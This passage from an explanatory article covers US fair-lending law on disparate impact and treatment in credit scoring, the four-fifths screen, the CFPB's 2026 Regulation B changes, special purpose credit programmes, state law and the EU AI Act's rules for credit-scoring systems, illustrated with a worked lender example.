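2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting repayment.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another policy would meet the same need with a smaller gap.

One example in the old commentary was a minimum income requirement for an overdraft credit line. The requirement might exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate than other applicants, but the lender could probably keep it by showing that income was related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

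The five-band lender would have a good answer at step 2, because loans below its cutoff lose money on average. The dispute would then move to step 3, where equal approval rates would be a weak proposal. They lower the lender's profit and cause more defaults, so they don't meet its need as well as the single cutoff does.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court also warned that, without safeguards, such claims could lead companies to use numerical quotas, which would raise constitutional problems. A person suing over a statistical gap must therefore identify a policy that caused it.

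### Why separate cutoffs are risky

With a single cutoff, the five-band lender could equalise approval rates only by approving everyone or no one. Any other common rate needs a separate cutoff for each group. At a common rate of 80%, a refused applicant from B's 0.60 band could truthfully say that the lender would have approved someone from A with the same chance of repaying. If the groups are races, that is strong evidence of disparate treatment. The lender's wish to help group A would be a poor defence, because both statutes protect applicants of every race.

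The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules under the credit act, revised Regulation B in April 2026. The commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a credit-scoring system to use age, as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." Outside mortgages, lenders generally can't ask applicants their race except to test their own compliance, and they can't use those answers to judge creditworthiness.

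Training a model to equalise approval rates without giving it anyone's race doesn't clearly avoid the problem. The CFPB's new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. Since this covers advantaging, it seems to apply to a lender that trains its model to favour postcodes where group A lives in order to approve more of group A. Such a model may also pick the wrong people, as the hair-length experiment by Lipton and colleagues showed.

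Meursault and colleagues tested a lower cutoff for poorer neighbourhoods, which is easier to defend because neighbourhood income isn't a protected characteristic. But a lender that chose those neighbourhoods as a substitute for race would face the same objection. The outcome could depend on the lender's internal records of why it adopted the policy.

### The four-fifths ratio

Lenders often screen for disparate impact by dividing a group's approval rate by the highest approval rate of any group. A common screen flags any ratio below 0.8. The five-band lender's ratio is 0.69 (55% divided by 80%), so it should investigate what causes the gap.

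The 0.8 comes from employment law. In the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, four federal agencies said they would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference could still count if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it involved only a few people. For example, a lender that approves 11 of 20 applicants from A and 16 of 20 from B also has a ratio of 0.69, but chance could plausibly explain the difference.

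Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B contains a four-fifths ratio, though some papers on algorithmic fairness attribute it to the Act. The confusion may have arisen because the old Regulation B took its effects test from employment cases. A lender can still be sued if its ratio is above 0.8, and a lower ratio doesn't prove that it broke the law.

The ratio can also make a large difference look small. In 2024, lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants for home purchase loans. If they approved everyone else, the ratio of approval rates was 0.83, which passes the screen, even though Black applicants were more than twice as likely to be denied. A stricter lender can fail the screen with the same applicants and equally accurate scores. If a default costs the five-band lender 6 instead of 3, its single cutoff approves 30% of A and 60% of B, for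 a ratio of 0.5.

The table shows three ways the original lender could pass the screen.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Change in total defaults | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 0.75 | 55% | 80% | 0.69 | – | 2,090 |
| Approve 90 more people in A | 64% | 80% | 0.80 | +36 | 2,036 |
| Refuse 450 more people in B | 55% | 69% | 0.80 | −90 | 2,000 |
| Lower the cutoff to 0.60 for everyone | 80% | 92% | 0.87 | +292 | 1,652 |

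Approving more people in A alone is the cheapest option, but it requires a separate cutoff for each group. Refusing more people in B also requires separate cutoffs, and it adds no loans in A while turning away 360 people in B who would have repaid. Lowering the cutoff for everyone avoids disparate treatment, but it costs the lender much more and causes the most defaults. A lender that treats 0.8 as a target could therefore end up with a bigger legal problem than it started with, or make many more bad loans.

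### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When the ratio is low, a lender is safer looking for a model that predicts repayment equally well and produces a smaller gap. Its opponent would propose such a model in step 3 of an impact case, so the search prepares the lender for that step.

The lender trains several candidate models with different features or learning methods. It tests each one on past applicants whose records it left out of training, measuring how well the predictions match actual repayment and what each group's approval rate would be. Among the models that predict about equally well, it picks the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups. The lender uses group membership, or an estimate of it, to compare the models, but the chosen model doesn't take that information as an input, and the lender applies one cutoff to everyone.

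Suppose the rent records from the earlier example split the 0.60 band into a safer and a riskier half in both groups. The five-band lender can then approve the safer halves without changing its cutoff, which adds 125 people in A and 240 in B. Its approval rates rise to 67.5% and 86%, and its profit rises by 73. The ratio of the two rates improves to 0.78, still below the 0.80 needed to pass the four-fifths screen.

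Without new information of this kind, a search is unlikely to narrow the gap much, because better modelling alone did little in the studies by Blattner and Nelson and by Meursault and colleagues.

Choosing a model partly for its effect on racial groups also carries some legal risk. The CFPB gave as one reason for ending the effects test that fear of impact claims might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when they develop their policies. Opponents replied that the agency had given no examples of this. A lender is in a stronger position if the model it picks predicts at least as well as the others and each feature has an obvious connection to repayment.

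### The 2026 change to the credit act's rules

The CFPB's rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for one. Under the CFPB's reading, the five-band lender's approval gap would no longer violate the act unless someone proved intentional discrimination.

The CFPB bases its reading on the statute's wording. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but has no phrase about the results of a lender's actions. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on those words in 2015.

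Critics have a good reply. The Court also allowed impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which has no such phrase either. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if impact claims didn't exist, and that the credit act has nothing similar. Critics also cite a 1976 Senate report saying that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB gives the report little weight compared with the text of the law.

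The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows impact claims. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have accepted them and two others have assumed they are possible, but none analysed the act's wording closely. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's guide for lenders, says it is unclear whether the courts will agree with the agency.

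Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. NCLC notes that this suit doesn't ask for a temporary block, so it didn't delay the rule. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*; Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). NCLC is one of the organisations representing these plaintiffs.

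Federal enforcement has also shrunk. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the credit act against many lenders that aren't banks. In August 2026 it stopped bringing disparate impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The changes remove some of the legal pressure on lenders to narrow gaps in approval rates, but they don't make equal approval rates easier to adopt. The ban on disparate treatment remains, and separate cutoffs by race are as risky as before.

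### Special purpose credit programmes

Until July 2026, lenders had one fairly clear legal way to apply an easier standard to a particular racial group. The credit act allows special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to people who would otherwise have trouble getting it. A for-profit lender could write a plan that identified the group and explained the programme's lending standards. It could then limit the programme to members of that group, provided that under its usual standards they would probably have been denied credit or given worse terms.

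The five-band lender could have used such a programme to make some of the 250 extra loans in group A needed to equalise approval rates. The programme would not have allowed it to lend less in group B by raising the ordinary cutoff there.

The CFPB's new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join a programme. To use another protected characteristic, such as religion, they must have evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of it. The programme must also serve people who would not otherwise get the credit at all; it is no longer enough that they would get it on worse terms. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* explains that the CFPB was worried about constitutional limits on racial preferences and cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard.

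Federal agencies have also withdrawn their encouragement of these programmes. The CFPB cancelled its 2020 guidance on designing them, PYMNTS reported in June (*CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026), and called the guidance "now outdated" (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August, seven agencies rescinded a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to offer such programmes (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026).

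The new restrictions apply only to for-profit lenders. The credit act still allows nonprofit programmes for disadvantaged people and programmes that a government has authorised by law. For-profit lenders can also design programmes around characteristics the credit act doesn't protect. In its commentary, the CFPB suggests products for people who have little experience with credit, or whose past lenders may not report to the credit agencies. A programme like this could reach many creditworthy people in group A, along with similar people in group B.

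### What remains under housing and state law

Mortgage lenders still have to watch for disparate impact. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that people can still sue under the Fair Housing Act. Repealing the regulation wouldn't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

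Disparate impact claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans now rest mainly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

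| Law | Loans covered | Can a neutral policy be illegal because of its effects? | Can a lender set separate cutoffs by race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All consumer and business credit | No, according to the CFPB; two lawsuits challenge its rule | Generally no |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home-related loans | Yes | Generally no |
| State law | Varies | Yes in some states | State law can't remove the federal ban |

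A lender that works in several states may therefore need to keep testing all its loans for unequal effects. Lawyers writing on Mondaq similarly warn lenders not to abandon impact analysis altogether.

As Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it forces lenders to make race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits. This conflict between state and federal law would be serious if lenders could satisfy the state only by setting separate cutoffs, but less so if they could do it by finding a better model and applying it to everyone in the same way. A lender with limited funds can add loans in group A only by making fewer in group B. Some opponents of the CFPB's rule argued that helping one group need not hurt another because the number of loans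 isn't fixed, but that doesn't hold for such a lender.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, unless it is meant to detect financial fraud. Companies that build these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct those biases. Lenders must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

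The Act doesn't require equal approval rates, name any other fairness measure or set a minimum ratio. Separate EU directives ban indirect discrimination by race and sex in the supply of services. Indirect discrimination is similar to disparate impact, and under both a company can try to justify its policy.

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set the duties for high-risk credit scoring to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lenders with European customers should check the current legal text before planning around either date.
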